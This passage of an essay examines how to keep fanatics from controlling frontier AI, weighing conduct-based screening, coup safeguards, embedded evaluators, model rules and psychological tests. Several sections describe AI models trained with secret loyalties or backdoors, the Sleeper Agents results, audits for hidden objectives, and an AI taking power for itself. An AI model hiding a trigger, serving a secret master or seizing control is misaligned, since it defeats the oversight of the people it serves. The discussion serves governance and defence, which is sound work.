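Anyone who screened AI executives for fanaticism would need help from experts, many of whom already think their opponents are fanatics. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that concern about AI risk had "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". In *The Compendium* (2024), Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues, who fear that AI will wipe out humanity, called one group driving the AI race "zealots", meaning people who want AI to replace humans as a superior species.

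Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today" in *Against Longtermism* (2021). Longtermists give great weight to the far future, and many work on AI safety. Müller and Spielkamp are more restrained in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, but they describe both the hope that AI will save humanity and the fear that AI will destroy it as "extreme positions". They prefer to discuss the harms and responsibilities of existing systems.

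Some of these accusations have a basis. Andreessen's later *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) lists enemies and says that preventing AI that could have saved lives is "a form of murder". Longtermists can calculate that an enormous future outweighs almost any harm today, and one commenter on the fanaticism essay warned that a dogmatic person might use this reasoning to justify anything. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that effective altruism may risk becoming fanatical.

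But harsh language about opponents is very different from readiness to kill them, and nothing in these texts shows the full triad. A panel drawn from one camp might easily forget this when judging the others. Belief tests would be particularly risky here because the disputed beliefs are about AI. A panel that treated strong fear of AI as a sign of fanaticism would exclude some of the people most likely to object to a reckless project. Treating strong enthusiasm the same way would exclude many of the people who build the systems.

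### What a conduct test saves and gives up

A test limited to conduct avoids most of these quarrels. Garrison would pass, although he went to jail in 1830 for libeling a merchant who shipped slaves. Believers in any religion or theory of AI would pass as long as they had not hurt, threatened or deceived anyone. The panel could also give reasons that people who don't share its beliefs could check.

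The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1868, excludes people from office for their conduct rather than their beliefs. It bars anyone who swore to support the Constitution and then took part in a rebellion. It applied to former Confederate officials, but a Southerner who still believed in secession could hold office if he had never broken such an oath. The bar has been hard to enforce. Congress lifted it for most former Confederates in 1872, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that states cannot use it to keep candidates for federal office off the ballot.

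Conduct tests are not morally neutral either, because they usually rely on the law to define bad conduct. In the 1850s, slavery was legal in half of the United States, and helping someone escape from it was a federal crime. Nelson Mandela helped found the armed wing of the African National Congress in 1961, and a South African court convicted him of sabotage in 1964. A lifelong bar on people convicted of political violence would have kept him from becoming president in 1994. A fair conduct test would let people explain what they did and show that they had changed, as the British banking rules do.

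The main drawback of a conduct test is delay, since it excludes people only after they have done something wrong. Loewenstein complained that democracies wait until their enemies are strong enough to win, and a conduct test has the same fault. Waiting is even riskier when the person could use AI to escape the regulator's control.

Screeners can act somewhat earlier if they treat threats and calls for violence as conduct. This would cover Lenin's demand for a war of extermination in 1906, eleven years before he took power, but not Garrison or King. Screeners can establish what people have urged others to do more easily than how certain they feel. A binding rule probably can't go further than this without becoming a judgment on beliefs.

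## The case for dividing power instead of screening people

A fair test based on conduct would clear a patient fanatic who has never threatened anyone. Some people would therefore rather arrange control of AI so that it matters less who is in charge. Karl Popper took this view of politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. He thought it more useful to ask how to organize institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers can be prevented from doing too much damage" than to ask who should rule, as philosophers had since Plato.

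*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the Oxford research group Forethought, gives the fullest version of this argument as applied to AI. The safeguards it proposes would apply equally to a fanatic, a cynic and a well-meaning chief executive, so nobody would have to judge anyone's beliefs.

### How AI could replace a ruler's helpers

Would-be dictators have always needed many other people, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, hard-liners in the Soviet leadership tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. An army of AI-controlled weapons would have no such officers, and the weapons would refuse an order only if somebody had designed them to.

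Davidson and colleagues describe several ways AI could remove this check. In the most visible, a head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow the leader's orders. Each replacement may look like a sensible way to save money, but it also removes someone who could have refused an order.

A secret loyalty would be harder to notice. An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its official users but would act for somebody else at a critical moment. The head of an AI company could have engineers train one into a model that the army later buys. The model might do its job well for years and then carry out the executive's orders during a coup. The loyalty could also spread, because companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones, and a disloyal model could pass its loyalty on to them.

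In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a simple hidden behavior into models, which wrote safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and added security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. When the researchers provoked it and trained against it, some models got better at hiding it. Responding to a date is much simpler than staying loyal to someone through the confusion of a real coup, but a company can't count on ordinary training to fix a model that somebody has tampered with.

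Exclusive access may be enough for a plotter, even without a secret loyalty. Exclusive access means that a few people can use much more capable AI than anyone else has, as a company's leaders can before a new model is released. They could set a huge number of copies to work on strategy, hacking or weapons design, and the people who would have to stop them might not know the model exists.

One reader of the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that a plotter who replaces human helpers with AI has to trust the AI, since few humans are left to keep it in check. If the AI has aims of its own, it could easily take the power for itself.

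### How the safeguards would stop a fanatical insider

Suppose the chief executive of a frontier AI company secretly believes that half of humanity is irredeemably evil, and has a year to prepare a coup. If the company has trained its models never to help with coups, the executive can't just ask them for a plan. The executive could order a version without that rule, but Davidson and colleagues want the models that do AI research to refuse this kind of work too. The executive would then need human engineers who understood what they were doing, and any of them might tell someone.

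If the executive finds willing engineers, an audit might still expose what they build. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it had only an ordinary customer's access to the model and could not see the weights or the training data. An outside auditor who may only chat with a finished model would be in much the same position.

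Sharing access would shrink the executive's advantage. If the legislature, the security services and rival companies can use equally capable AI, they can find and repair the software flaws the executive hopes to exploit. To help them know what to prepare for, Davidson and colleagues want companies to disclose what their models can do, which rules the models follow and how the companies themselves use them. An executive who diverted a third of the company's computing power to a private project would then have to lie about it, and a regulator can punish lying without assessing anyone's ideology.

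They also recommend that governments prevent any single official from directing enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces buy their AI systems from several suppliers so that one tampered model can't take over the whole army.

All these safeguards have to be in place before a fanatic takes charge, because a chief executive who already controls the company can refuse to adopt them.

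### Joint authorization inside a company

One way to divide power is to require several people to approve the most dangerous actions, such as copying model weights or changing what a model is trained to do. Thiergart and colleagues include such a rule in their draft security standard, and Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it requires two people to authorize access to weights. In its legislative framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company also asks that all frontier developers protect their systems against insiders as well as outside attackers.

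Cryptography can enforce such a rule. In 1979 the computer scientist Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret key among several people so that only a chosen number of them together can recover it. If any two people should be enough, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives a different point on the line. Two people can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but one point reveals nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. Requiring three people takes a parabola instead of a line. Splitting the key protects a model's weights in storage. A model in daily use is already unlocked, so the company also needs software that holds back risky commands until a second person approves them.

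The value of a two-person rule depends heavily on whom it covers and who the second person is. American missile crews work in pairs so that no single officer can launch a weapon, yet the president alone can order a launch. A rule that covers only an AI company's engineers would likewise let its chief executive act alone. Fanatics also cooperate readily with fellow believers, whereas selfish plotters may betray each other. A founder who hires from one devoted movement could fill every approving role with people who would never object.

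One remedy is to give some of the keys to outsiders. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, protects a master key this way. At each of its two secure sites, at least three of seven volunteers from the wider internet community must take part before anyone can use the key. An AI company could protect its weights the same way, with keyholders whom the chief executive can't dismiss.

### Outside evaluators and courts

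An evaluator who works inside the company can see much more than a keyholder, who sees only the requests that reach them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on every frontier AI company to give a team of outsiders lasting access similar to an employee's. The team would report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. He compares its members to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

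Amodei proposed the evaluators out of concern about AI systems escaping control, not as a defense against fanatics, but their access could also expose a human plot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before release, and that the model could corrupt its successor in that time. An executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would probably also work on it during this period, so a test of the finished product would come too late.

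Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it concedes that nobody has yet settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them.

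OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such arrangements can't restrain a company at all, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. The last point matters most in the case of a fanatic, since a chief executive planning a coup would dismiss the evaluators first. Their dismissal would alert the public, but that would help only if somebody else had the power to act.

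A law could solve part of this problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines legislation that would make risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators compulsory, so a chief executive could no longer cancel the inspections. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint, pace the development of the most capable models, and let the government block risky training. The plan may not become law soon. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Democrats to be more willing to regulate AI when they take control of Congress in January, but notes that the White House may resist.

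The wording of any such law will matter a great deal. Under one framework that Khan criticizes, a developer may release its model if the federal evaluators miss their deadline, so a fanatical executive could wait out a slow evaluation and then release the model.

Evaluators also need courts or officials who can act on what they find. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure only after it accepted conditions, including that its safety committee could halt a release. A chief executive who ignored the committee would face a legal fight with two states. But such fights can take years, which may be too slow to stop a coup that might take days.

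### Competing developers or one shared project

Outside checks matter less if no single company is far ahead. If five developers had similar models, a fanatic who ran one of them would face four rivals of roughly equal strength. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar leaned against merging the leading Western efforts, mainly because a single project would give too few people too much power. Several developers can limit one another, and each would find it harder to control a government that also depends on the others.

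This protection lasts only while the developers stay close in capability. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody else can close it. Amodei proposes his speed limits for safety reasons, but they might also help preserve the balance between companies.

Other writers prefer a single project that many countries control together. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed that one secure international institution develop advanced AI and that its member states ban such work everywhere else. A fanatic who rose to the top of one company or government would have to win over the other members or break away, which would be hard to hide.

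MacAskill and Hadshar suggest a less drastic model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites. When it began in 1964, the United States held about 61 percent of the votes, but important decisions normally also needed support from members with at least another 12.5 percent. The United States therefore kept most of its influence but could not decide everything alone. An AI project could use a similar rule for training or deploying a new model, and each member state could hold part of the key to the weights.

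Competition spreads the technology among several developers, but each still has its own boss, who may answer to nobody. A joint project shares authority but keeps the best technology in one place, where a successful coup would capture all of it. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless other risks make it necessary, and to secure any central project against coups from the start.

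### Public access and open weights

The most radical way to divide power is to give advanced AI to everybody. When OpenAI started in 2015, Elon Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Mark Zuckerberg similarly argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that open source would ensure "power isn’t concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He mainly used "open source" to mean open weights, which anyone may download and run.

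Open weights restrain an owner in a way that ordinary public access does not, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A company that offers its model only over the internet can change it overnight or shut it off, as xAI's changes to Grok and Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 showed. With open weights, researchers can also search for hidden behavior without asking permission, although finding it may still be very hard.

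But the weights are much less useful without the computing power to run them at scale, so a citizen who can run one copy can't compete with a company that can run millions. Publishing them also doesn't give anyone access to a stronger model that the company keeps to itself, so exclusive access remains largely intact. And it lets any fanatic with enough hardware use the model, which is the main reason many people who want to divide power don't go as far as supporting open weights.

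### Limits built into the AI itself

All these arrangements depend on people outside the fanatic's circle noticing and acting in time. A model that refuses to help would slow the fanatic down even if nobody noticed. Anthropic has written a rule requiring such refusals into the "constitution" for its Claude models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes the company's instruction that Claude "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways". Anthropic adds that the rule applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", and compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters.

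Anthropic's reasoning is close to that of Davidson and colleagues. The company wants Claude to be one of the "many hands" that can refuse to help with a seizure of power. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by fair means, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. However, Claude's constitution covers only the models Anthropic offers for general use, and the company trains some specialized models that don't fully fit it. An insider who could use a more obedient model would meet less resistance.

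OpenAI relies more on its own promises. In the red lines of its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI commits never to let anyone use its models for mass violence and also rules out "eroding participation in civic processes". *Our approach to the Model Spec* includes a promise that restricts the company directly, which is that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will "never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity". System messages are instructions that the user normally doesn't see. This promise would forbid an instruction like the one for Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk.

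In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around five values, one of which is human agency, or helping people choose and act for themselves (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

The companies disagree about how much political judgment a model should exercise. OpenAI says that training models to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Anthropic's rule requires Claude to judge which uses of power are legitimate. A model could get that wrong and, for example, refuse to help a lawful government in a disputed election.

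Law-following AI would rely less on the company's values. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, whoever gives the order. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents loyal enough to commit crimes for the people they serve. A human henchman may hold back out of conscience or fear of prison, but the threat of prison doesn't deter software. A fanatic who wanted to assassinate a rival or rig an election would get no help from a law-following agent, even if nobody had recognized the fanatic beforehand.

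Having AI follow the law works best against someone who still has to break it. In March 1933 the German parliament, with its Communist members arrested or in hiding, passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws by itself. An AI system that only followed statutes would have obeyed many of that government's later orders. A rule about legitimacy might have led it to refuse, but the system would then have needed the kind of political judgment that OpenAI wants to avoid. Designers could combine the two approaches by having AI follow the law in ordinary cases and refuse, in a few extreme ones, to help anyone escape elections and courts altogether.

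### Who writes the rules

Somebody has to write these limits, and that person could be a fanatic. OpenAI writes its Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A contributor to Lawfare asks where Anthropic gets the authority to give its product a "constitution". Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic doesn't say who is in charge of changing the document or who must approve a change.

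Publishing the rules is part of the answer. OpenAI has put its Model Spec in the public domain and said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would regularly publish new versions, along with the prompts it had used to test its models. Anyone can compare two versions, as Mowshowitz did, and would notice if the passage on civic participation disappeared. The legal scholar Yuval Shany thinks Claude's constitution contributes to accountability partly because it reveals things a company might prefer to keep quiet, such as the general priority it gives Anthropic's interests over users'. But he adds in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the transparency could have been more meaningful.

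A fanatic could publish one set of rules and train the model on another, so someone has to check the model against the published rules. *SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, describes an automated way to do this. The researchers took more than 100 statements from companies' published rules, generated prompts to test each one, and had the companies' own models judge the answers. They tested 16 models from six developers and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. Such tests can catch a company that openly drops a rule. They are much less likely to catch a secret loyalty that stays hidden until a signal triggers it, especially since honest companies' models break their rules too. Evaluators who watch the training itself would have a better chance of finding one.

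The last part of the answer is to require several signatures. Most of a model's rules have to be easy to change, and Mowshowitz agrees that it's too early to make Claude's constitution hard to amend. But a company could promise not to weaken the few clauses about seizing power unless its board, its outside evaluators and perhaps a public body all agree. Several companies could adopt the same clauses, so that any company that withdrew would stand out. A founder who controls the votes and chooses the signatories could still get around this, so at least one signatory would have to be someone the founder can't appoint or dismiss. Guaranteeing that would probably take a law.

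## Whether fanaticism can be measured well enough

Someone has to choose the outsiders who hold a key to a model's weights or approve changes to its rules, and a fanatic among them would be as hard to recognize as a fanatical chief executive. Psychologists have studied parts of this problem since the 1950s, using questionnaires about certainty and violence, experiments on what makes people fanatical, and checklists for assessing suspected terrorists. These tools can often distinguish between groups of honest volunteers. Screening is harder because screeners have to find rare individuals who may be lying and predict what they would do with power they have never had.

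### What the questionnaires measure

The oldest questionnaires are about certainty. In *The Open and Closed Mind* (1960), the psychologist Milton Rokeach presented a dogmatism scale on which agreeing with any item raised the score, so people who tend to agree with any statement also scored high. Bob Altemeyer later wrote a more balanced scale, with items such as "The things I believe in are so completely true, I could never doubt them." In one of his studies, high scorers were less likely than other students to change their minds after reading contradictory Gospel accounts of the Resurrection, which suggests the scale measures resistance to evidence. But certainty is only one component of the fanatical triad, and many dogmatic people don't hate anyone.

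The militant extremist mindset scale covers more of the triad. In *Militant extremist mind-set*, Stankov, Saucier and Knežević (2010) gave 2,424 people in nine countries 56 statements drawn from the writings of terrorist groups and from texts about terrorism. The answers fell into three clusters, which became subscales with 24 items in total. *Contextual and Psychological Predictors of Militant Extremist Mindset in Youth* gives an example item from each. The Proviolence subscale includes "Armed struggle is the only way that youths can redeem themselves and their society", Vile World includes "The present-day world is vile and miserable", and Divine Power includes "At a critical moment, divine power will step in to help our people".

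Only Proviolence comes close to measuring readiness to use any means. Divine Power measures ordinary religiosity, as Stankov and colleagues acknowledge. Furnham, Horne and Grover (2020) gave the scale to 506 paid online volunteers for *Correlates of the Militant Extremist Mindset*, and Divine Power scores correlated at 0.70 with how religious people said they were. Vile World includes a complaint about "the cult of markets and the rule of multinational companies", and political liberals scored slightly higher on it once the researchers allowed for other factors. The three scores were almost unrelated, with no two correlating above 0.23. An employer who added them up would flag devout believers and critics of capitalism who do not support violence.

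Proviolence looks more useful on its own, because most people clearly reject it. The volunteers averaged 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 7. But people don't firmly reject extremist statements in general. Pacific Standard's *The Potential Militant Extremist Inside Each of Us* quotes Gerard Saucier, one of the scale's creators, on earlier surveys of students. He reasoned that people would disagree with such statements if extremist thinking were bizarre, but "they're failing to disavow them". A typical student agreed with some and disagreed with others, so a strict threshold would flag many ordinary students.

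Other researchers measure what people say they would do. Sophia Moskalenko and Clark McCauley's Activism and Radicalism Intention Scales (2009) separate legal action for one's group, such as joining or giving money to an organization, from illegal and violent action, such as attacking police who are beating its members. The distinction is useful to a screener because a campaigner like King would score high only on the legal scale. The scales still rely on people to predict and admit their own lawbreaking.

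Identity fusion is the feeling of being one with a group. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate statements such as "I am one with my group", or to choose from pictures of two circles that overlap to different degrees. It is one of the few measures that researchers have used in a war. In 2011 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues surveyed 179 Libyan rebels, and nearly half of the front-line fighters said they were more closely bonded to their battalion than to their own families. So fusion seems to go with readiness to risk one's life. But the rebels were fighting a dictator, and a high score indicates devotion but not what the person is devoted to.

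Tests for sacred values have a similar weakness. Researchers ask people whether any benefit, however large, would make it acceptable to give up something such as a holy site. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* treats such values as almost a defining feature of fanatics, but notes that some people also hold human rights sacred. A screener who excluded everyone with a sacred value would exclude these people too.

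Nearly all these scales lack evidence linking scores to actual violence, because researchers usually check one questionnaire against another or against what people say they might do. Obaidi, Skaar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring extremist archetypes*, divided extremists into five types, including the "adventurer" and the "misfit", and found that four of the five were associated with violent intentions among about 300 white majority members. A replication in a similar sample also found links with violent intentions. Bélanger, Snook and colleagues (2026), in *The role of moral identity in ideological obsession and violent extremism*, ran six studies testing whether obsessive passion for a cause was related to support for political violence. Far fewer people commit violence than support it, and Stankov (2014), in *What goes on in the mind of a militant extremist?*, points out that only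 a few of those with strong ideological views ever get involved in it.

Nobody seems to have given any of these questionnaires to chief executives or ministers, or to job applicants who would be turned away for a bad score.

### Certainty when most people disagree

In *Discordant Knowing*, Gollwitzer, Olcaysoy Okten and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what turns certainty into fanaticism. Discordant knowing means feeling certain of something while believing that most other people think it wrong or unknowable. They theorize that this clash feels threatening, and that people respond by attacking opponents, refusing to hear counterarguments or joining extreme groups that agree with them.

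They ran nine studies with 3,277 participants. In the first, online volunteers named a view that mattered to them. The researchers then led some of them to think of it as a view they were certain of but most people reject, some as one they were certain of and most people share, and some as one they held with some doubt and most people reject. The first group gave the most fanatical answers. Across the studies, people who were certain of a view that others opposed scored on average 0.55 standard deviations higher on fanaticism than people who had doubts about such a view. If you picked one person at random from each group, the certain one would have the higher score about 65 percent of the time. This is respectable support for the theory, but the difference is far too small for judging an individual.

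The experiments also suggest that fanaticism is partly a reaction to circumstances. Opposition from a majority increased it, but there was no convincing evidence that opposition from a single person did. In one study, teaching people to see the threat differently prevented the increase. PsyPost's *New research has uncovered a psychological mechanism that underlies fanaticism* (2022) notes that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. If a few minutes of framing can change people's answers, a candidate's score may depend on what happened that week. A board might even make a candidate more fanatical by telling them that everyone found their views alarming.

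The last study compared 14 Jehovah's Witnesses with 19 other Christians. Gollwitzer and colleagues measured discordant knowing by averaging a person's certainty and the opposition they perceived, each on a scale from 1 to 7, and subtracting the gap between the two. A person with a 7 on each scale gets a score of 7, while someone who is completely certain but perceives no opposition gets −2. The Witnesses averaged 4.64 and the other Christians 2.83, a difference of about one standard deviation. Every Witness chose the highest level of certainty.

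The researchers treat Jehovah's Witnesses as a fanatical group, citing their refusal of blood transfusions and their shunning of former members. But Witnesses refuse military service, so they lack the triad's third component. The formula would also miss some real fanatics. A Nazi official in Berlin in 1938 could easily have felt that most people around him agreed with him, and a founder who has hired only admirers could easily feel the same.

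### How many fanatics there are

The survey about creating hell in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is more directly relevant to the worry about AI, because respondents said what they would want done to the wicked. Of the survey's fanaticism items, the view that society should always uphold one's own core principles, whether or not others agree, correlated most strongly with wanting a hell. Even that correlation, 0.37, leaves about 86 percent of the variation in wanting a hell unexplained.

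The answers were also unstable. In the Pakistani sample, 51 percent agreed that we should create hell. Only 25 percent also chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and only 10.5 percent gave both answers and also said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. Just 13 percent of the Pakistani participants had passed the quality checks. Counting only people who consistently supported creating hell, the share was 11 to 14 percent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. These numbers are worrying if they are even roughly right. But a measure that falls from 51 to 10.5 percent after two follow-up questions is no basis for rejecting a job applicant, who would have more reason to lie than these participants did.

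The essay's estimate that 6 to 12 percent of humanity is fanatical relies on polls by others, many 10 to 20 years old. Althaus and co-authors use support for ideological violence as their main sign of fanaticism. They estimate that the world's fanatics include 200 to 250 million Christians, about 400 million Muslims, 50 to 400 million ethnic nationalists, and 5 to 50 million communists and other left-wing revolutionaries. Allowing for overlap, they arrive at a total of 500 million to 1 billion people. As a check, they cite Gallup data suggesting that about 760 million adults think it is sometimes justified for individuals or small groups to target and kill civilians.

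Some of the polls are a poor guide to violence. The figure for Christians draws partly on the 20 percent of American adults who agree that God has called Christians to "exercise dominion" over American society, which a person could believe while intending only to vote. The authors reject a poll about patriots resorting to violence as too ambiguous, because respondents may have been thinking of an ordinary war. They also warn that some people's stated support for violence may be only talk, and that others may hide their support.

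Nobody has measured the base rate among people who might control frontier AI, meaning the share of fanatics in that group before any test. It could be well below 6 percent, because scientific training and work with colleagues from many countries may put fanatics off. It could also be higher in the posts that offer the most power.

### Checklists for suspected terrorists

Police and prison psychologists have tools that focus on conduct. Two of the best known are the Violent Extremism Risk Assessment, now VERA-2R, and the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18. Both guide a trained professional's judgment rather than producing an automatic score. An assessor using VERA-2R rates a person's beliefs, contacts, capabilities, motives and protective influences, then judges the overall risk. Eight of the 18 signs in TRAP-18, such as telling a third party about a planned attack, are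 warnings that an attack may be near.

Most of the evidence for these tools comes from past cases. J. Reid Meloy and Paul Gill (2016) applied TRAP-18 to 111 lone terrorists and found that about 70 percent had shown at least half of the signs. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how many harmless people have the same signs. A later study compared a few dozen attackers with people who had worried the authorities but not attacked, and some of the signs distinguished the two groups. But the researchers worked from files on people whose histories were already known, which is much easier than identifying future attackers.

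Australia has used VERA-2R to help decide whether convicted terrorists should stay in detention after their sentences end. In 2020 Emily Corner and Helen Taylor of the Australian National University reviewed it and another tool for the government. They found so little evidence behind the choice of risk factors that they saw no reason to expect the predictions to be better than chance. The government failed to give the report to defense lawyers who could have used it, and a judge later criticized the responsible minister for this.

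Even a well-tested version of TRAP-18 might be useless for screening executives. Its longer-term signs include failure at work and the lack of a lasting intimate relationship, because many lone attackers are isolated and frustrated. A fanatic who has risen to the top of an AI company has not failed at work and is probably not isolated.

### Judging leaders from what they say

Leaders rarely fill in questionnaires, but they leave speeches, interviews and posts, and political psychologists have analyzed such material for decades. Peter Suedfeld and Dennis Rank (1976) scored the writings of 19 revolutionary leaders for complexity, meaning how far a text recognizes different points of view and connects them. Those who kept their influence after the revolution had usually written in simple terms during the struggle and in more complex terms afterward. Simple language can therefore be a phase or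 a tactic, and a screener who studied a leader's words from only one stage could overestimate or underestimate their fanaticism.

Language models have made this kind of analysis much cheaper. Gaël Le Mens and Aina Gallego (2025) had models place political texts on ideological scales, and the best models' results correlated above 0.9 with benchmarks such as experts' ratings. This shows that models can identify a speaker's position. But a fanatic and a radical with doubts may take the same position, so the screener also needs to know how the speaker holds it.

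Devin Wright, Jisun An and Yong-Yeol Ahn (2025) came closer to this with a system that estimates identity fusion from a person's writing, partly by detecting metaphors that merge the writer with a group. Its scores matched people's questionnaire answers better than those of earlier automated methods. Personality seems harder to infer from text. When Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 infer personality traits from Facebook posts, the inferred traits correlated with users' own questionnaire answers at only about 0.29. Today's models are far more capable and would probably do better, but nobody appears to have tested whether a model can tell from early speeches which leaders will later commit atrocities.

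Such a test would be tricky to run, because language models are trained on text that describes how the famous cases ended. If a model gives *Mein Kampf* a very high score for fanaticism, it may simply have recognized the book.

Speakers can also adjust what they say to their audience. In lectures in 1970, Ayatollah Khomeini argued that Islamic jurists should govern. In interviews near Paris in late 1978, he told Western journalists that he did not want to rule personally, and many listeners expected him to leave government to politicians. A few months later he was the most powerful man in Iran. A model given the lectures as well as the interviews would have had good grounds to flag him, so the most useful evidence about a candidate may be what they said or wrote before they had a reason to be careful.

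### Whether candidates can fake it

Gaming is an even bigger problem for tests that people know they are taking. Furnham and colleagues found that volunteers who approved of violence scored slightly higher on self-monitoring, the habit of adapting one's behavior to the company. The correlation was only 0.17, but it suggests that the people a screener is looking for may be slightly better at hiding their views. A fanatic who will use any means for the cause will also presumably lie on a form.

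Some fanatics are proud of their beliefs and wouldn't bother to hide them, like the ISIS fighters who filmed their own atrocities. A questionnaire would therefore mostly catch fanatics who are careless or boastful. The ones it missed would be patient and deceitful, qualities that are useful for seizing power.

In the comments on Clare Diane Harris's post about measuring malevolence, Harris and William McAuliffe disagreed about whether better tests could solve this problem. McAuliffe had once hoped that behavioral experiments and analysis of people's free writing would help. He became pessimistic because measures that are harder to fake also tend to be much noisier, with more random error in each score. An ordinary questionnaire may therefore predict an individual's behavior better, even though people can distort their answers. Collecting everything a person has written online would reduce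 the noise, but he thought doing so without permission was too invasive. That objection is weaker for a head of government or a well-known founder, because much of their writing is already public.

Clare Diane Harris replied that self-report questionnaires are worse than useless for screening, and that researchers should look further at responses people can't easily control, such as electrical activity in the brain, changes in pupil size, and how strongly a person startles while looking at unpleasant images. She conceded that many of the effects found so far are small. She hoped to combine several measures whose errors are unrelated, so that one would catch what another missed. She argued that high cost matters less when screening for only a few very powerful posts.

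Her argument is statistically sound, but the measures she lists were developed for traits such as callousness, and a sincere fanatic may have normal reactions to suffering. Another of her examples suits fanaticism better. Some police forces secretly test officers' integrity by staging opportunities for corruption. Similarly, a company could have a supposed ally ask an engineer to bypass a safeguard for the good of the cause. This conduct test directly targets the readiness to use any means, but it is expensive and deceptive, and it would be very hard to carry out on a chief executive without their knowledge.

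Forced-choice questionnaires are a cheaper way to reduce faking. Candidates choose between statements that sound equally good, such as "I keep my promises" and "I stay calm under pressure", instead of rating each one separately. Mengyang Cao and Fritz Drasgow (2019) pooled earlier studies and found that scores on such tests rose only slightly when people had something to gain. This is encouraging for ordinary personality traits, but it is hard to see how the method would work for fanaticism, because a test writer would have to match a statement such as "some people deserve to suffer forever" with another that sounds no better or worse.

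The lie detector is the best-studied attempt to catch people who are hiding something. Harris cites an estimate that it is 77 to 95 percent accurate. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of the US National Academies calculated what would happen if a fairly accurate test were given to 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. If examiners set it to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail. If they set it to fail only about 40 people, eight of the spies would pass. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening their employees.

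Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while selling CIA secrets to Moscow, and Ana Montes passed one while spying for Cuba.

### What the errors would mean for a hiring committee

The committee's arithmetic applies to any test for a rare trait. Suppose 1,000 candidates want senior posts at AI companies, and 2 percent of them, or 20 people, are fanatics. The 2 percent is invented, though *What is malevolence?* gives the same figure as the minimum share of psychopaths in the general population. Suppose also that a test catches 80 percent of the fanatics and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else.

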